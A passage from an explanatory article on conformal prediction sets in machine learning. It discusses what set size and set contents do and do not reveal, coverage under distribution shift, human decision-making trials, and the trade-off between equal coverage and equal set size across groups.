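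A set also doesn't show which of its labels is more likely. Someone who gets two labels for a hard input, assumes a 90% chance that the set contains the true label, and splits it evenly will put 45% on each, though the true probabilities are 34% and 24%. Hullman and colleagues describe several such strategies, including one in which users rescale their prior beliefs to fit the set. They conclude that no single procedure is best for a user who wants the lowest expected loss. With calibrated probabilities, a user who has no extra information does best by calculating the expected loss of each action and choosing the action with the lowest.

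### Why a set is large

A large set can result from a weak model or a poor score function as well as from a difficult input, which is how people usually read it, and its size doesn't show which cause is responsible. In the ImageNet results described earlier, average set size depended heavily on both the classifier and the score function, although the photographs all came from the same dataset.

The right response to a large set depends on its cause. If the photograph is ambiguous, a second photograph may help. If the model is weak, it needs better training, and more information about this one input may do little. If the score is poor, the developer can often shrink the sets without new data.

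Running a second model on the same input can partly show whether a large set comes from the input or the model. If a more accurate model, calibrated to the same coverage target, usually returns one label where the first returned ten, the large set was mostly due to the first model. If several good models all return large sets, the input is probably ambiguous, though models trained on the same data can share the same weaknesses.

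### Which labels the set holds

ImageNet has separate labels for laptop and notebook computers, so a set with just those two leaves almost nothing to decide. A set with the two main kinds of stroke, a blocked vessel and a bleed, is the same size, but the choice between them is critical because a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding. A larger set of five rashes that all call for the same cream would be more useful to a doctor than the stroke set.

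Clinicians often care about one particular label. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses depend on whether the dangerous condition is in the set.

Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 result by Kiyani and others on how a cautious user should act on the labels in a set. If the user knows only the set and the marginal guarantee, and wants the best protection against bad outcomes, then for any α up to 0.5 they should treat the labels in the set as the only possibilities and take the action whose worst result among them is least bad. With {melanoma, psoriasis}, sending a psoriasis patient to a specialist wastes an appointment, but sending a melanoma patient home with a cream could be fatal, so the user should choose the specialist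 however unlikely melanoma is. With {eczema, psoriasis}, the same rule might well lead to the cream.

### Inputs unlike the test set

Empirical coverage and average set size describe the test distribution, and they carry over to new inputs only if those inputs come from the same distribution. The kidney disease models mentioned earlier fell far short of their target coverage on patients from another hospital database, and a doctor could not have known this from an individual set.

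Some medical papers suggest that conformal prediction gives protection here. Hullman's list includes papers that describe the score function as a measure of how unusual a patient is, as if it could detect a change in the patients. But when the model is confidently wrong about an input, the wrong label gets a low score, which is how many of the unfamiliar astronomical spectra described earlier got a single label. Hullman also objects to papers that present newer methods as robust to any shift. Even the least demanding of these requires the user to specify which kinds of shift to cover.

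Zhang and colleagues tested how people use sets when images are altered. Of the 600 people they recruited online, 599 gave valid responses. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and earned 25 cents per correct answer. Four photographs were ordinary test images. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other 12, making them unlike the model's training images.

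A quarter of the people got no help. The others saw the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a RAPS set with a 95% target. The labels in the RAPS sets appeared in order of confidence but without probabilities.

| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the RAPS sets | 20.4 labels | 38.5 labels |
| RAPS sets containing the true label | 95% | 95% |
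| Accuracy of the model's top label | 73% | 52% |
| Accuracy of people without help | 53% | 38% |
| Accuracy with the top label | 74% | 59% |
| Accuracy with the top ten labels | 76% | 59% |
| Accuracy with RAPS sets | 73% | 63% |

The RAPS sets were no better than the simpler displays on familiar images and slightly better on unfamiliar ones. Results varied much more with set size. On hard familiar photographs, people were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 53% when they averaged 51.5. Some of that drop may be because harder photographs tend to get larger sets.

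On hard unfamiliar photographs with sets of about 30 labels, people with sets were right 45% of the time, against 24% for people without help. With sets of about 91 labels, the figures were 51% and 52%. Although 90% of these larger sets contained the true label, they didn't help people find it.

The researchers chose the photographs to balance small and large sets, so these sets were much larger than usual. In the full test set, 56% of ordinary photographs got at most one label. Coverage was also unusually high, at 95% for the 40 altered photographs in the experiment, compared with 72% to 91% across alterations in the full set of altered images. The experiment shows how people use sets that grow as images get harder and still usually contain the true label, but not what people do when coverage falls. Jessica Hullman acknowledged this in another blog post, and doubted that users would know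 in advance when coverage would stay high.

### Do people decide better with conformal sets?

Tasks with fewer labels gave clearer results. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions: no help, the model's top three labels, or a RAPS set. The researchers chose α so that the conformal sets would contain the true label as often as the top three labels did. People who got either kind of help also saw the coverage rate.

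Each effect in the table is the difference in average accuracy between two groups of participants, divided by the standard deviation between people.

| Task | Possible labels | Coverage shown | Average conformal set | Effect against no help | Effect against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 94% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 92% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
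| Types of named entity in sentences | 10 | 98% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences favoured the conformal sets and were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. Conformal sets didn't make people consistently faster, and people with sets did worse than the model alone on two of the three tasks. One of these was the emotion task, where the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time.

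Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to conformal sets being smaller on average and varying in size with the model's uncertainty. The trial can't separate these two explanations. In a follow-up, 50 more people did the emotion task with the same model but a less well tuned RAPS score, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, about 1.2 standard errors below the original result, so the fall could be due to chance.

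People who got no help were also less accurate on inputs with larger conformal sets, so set size in these tasks was a sign of difficulty for people as well as for the model. But on some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as buckets and bandages, people who were given the sets tended to do worse than people on their own.

Participants seemed to take the stated coverage literally. They chose a label from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, within about a percentage point of the stated coverage. If the stated coverage is too high for some group of inputs, people may well rely on the sets too much for that group.

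### Equal coverage or equal set size

The usual remedy for uneven coverage between groups is a separate threshold for each group. Romano and others proposed equal coverage as a fairness standard in 2020, and many researchers adopted it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested whether equal coverage makes the benefits of prediction sets more equal.

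They recruited 600 people, 200 for each of three tasks, and each person answered 50 questions. One task was to identify a person's occupation from a photograph, with the people in the photographs grouped by age. The others were to identify an occupation from a short biography and an emotion from a voice recording, both grouped by gender. (The groups describe the people in the data, not the participants.)

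In each task, 50 people got no help, and 50 people were assigned to each of three kinds of set, all aimed at 90% coverage. The first kind used one conformal threshold for everyone, the second used a separate threshold for each group, and the third used a single probability cut-off that fixes the average set size and has no coverage guarantee.

The researchers calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer in each group, compared with no help, then divided the largest of these odds ratios by the smallest. A result of 1 means every group benefited equally. The gaps are the largest differences between any two groups.

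| Task | Type of set | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Separate thresholds | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Fixed average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Separate thresholds | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Fixed average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | One threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
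| | Separate thresholds | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Fixed average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

On all three tasks, using separate thresholds instead of one conformal threshold made coverage more equal but set sizes and benefits less equal. Sets with separate thresholds raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

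Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal average set size, or an equal share of singletons, in every group. The table supports this only in part. On the biographies, the fixed-size method had almost no size gap but the most unequal benefits. On the photographs, it had a larger size gap than the one-threshold method but more equal benefits.

The ratios are also uncertain. The paper doesn't test whether the difference between one threshold and separate thresholds is statistically significant. If the two were equally uneven, separate thresholds would do worse on all three tasks by chance one time in eight.

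The running example shows why equal coverage widens the size gap. Take the same two equally large groups as before, with 20% hard inputs in group A and 80% in group B, and use randomised LAC with an overall target of 90%:

| Approach | Group A, average size | Group A, coverage | Group B, average size | Group B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.49 | 95% | 2.94 | 85% |
| Equal coverage | 1.20 | 90% | 3.29 | 90% |
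| Equal average size | 2.60 | 100% | 2.60 | 80% |

Equalising coverage removes labels from group A's sets, which were already small, and adds labels to group B's. If people decide better with smaller sets, this helps group A, which was already doing better, and harms group B.

*Beyond Procedure*, a 2026 follow-up by Cresswell and others, compared five conformal methods using language models in place of human participants. Collecting 60,000 answers cost as little as $1, while payments for each earlier trial came to about £1,500. The study used the same three tasks as those trials and added one about predicting incomes, with people grouped by race. On all four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal with methods that had smaller coverage gaps and more equal with methods that had smaller size gaps.

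The follow-up favours the clustered thresholds described earlier, which depend on the label and not the person's group. They gave fairly equal benefits and still improved accuracy. Another method, which limits set size directly, also did well on equality, but its sets were larger on most tasks and it improved accuracy less.

Language models were only a rough substitute for people. On the three original tasks, separate thresholds gave less equal benefits than one threshold, both with language models and with people. But the ratio for separate thresholds was 1.79 with models and 1.28 with people on the voice task, and 1.08 with models and 1.33 with people on the biographies. Each trend across methods is also based on only five methods per task.

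### The case for equal coverage

The strength of these results depends on how people use the sets. Participants had to choose one label, which is easier with a short list. If a hospital instead tests for every condition in the set and stops investigating the rest, a miss is the main harm, and a group with 80% coverage has twice the miss rate of a group with 90%. The worst-case rule also protects the patients in a group only as well as the sets cover that group, because it treats every label outside the set as impossible.

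Equalizing set sizes can also make the sets worse for everyone. In the last row of the running example's table, group A's sets grow until they hold every label with any chance of being right, so its members get longer lists with almost no useful extra coverage. Group B's sets shrink, and one in five misses the true label. Larger sets for group B would at least be an accurate warning that its inputs are harder to classify.

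The ratio of benefits also measures only how evenly groups share the gains. On the voice task, separate thresholds raised the odds of a correct answer by 43% for female speakers and 12% for male speakers. Both groups still did better than with no help. In *Beyond Procedure*, the methods that calibrated by group improved accuracy most on the biographies, though not equally across groups.

Hullman's list of misreadings includes medical papers that dismiss conformal prediction because its coverage is only marginal, overlooking the methods that guarantee coverage for each class or group. A hospital with enough calibration data for each group can get equal coverage, but it then has to decide whether its doctors are better served by equal coverage or by sets of similar size. *Beyond Procedure* recommends deciding which kind of fairness is essential before building the system, and measuring both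 throughout. The human trials give that hospital only indirect evidence, because their participants were members of the public doing tasks that need no specialist knowledge.
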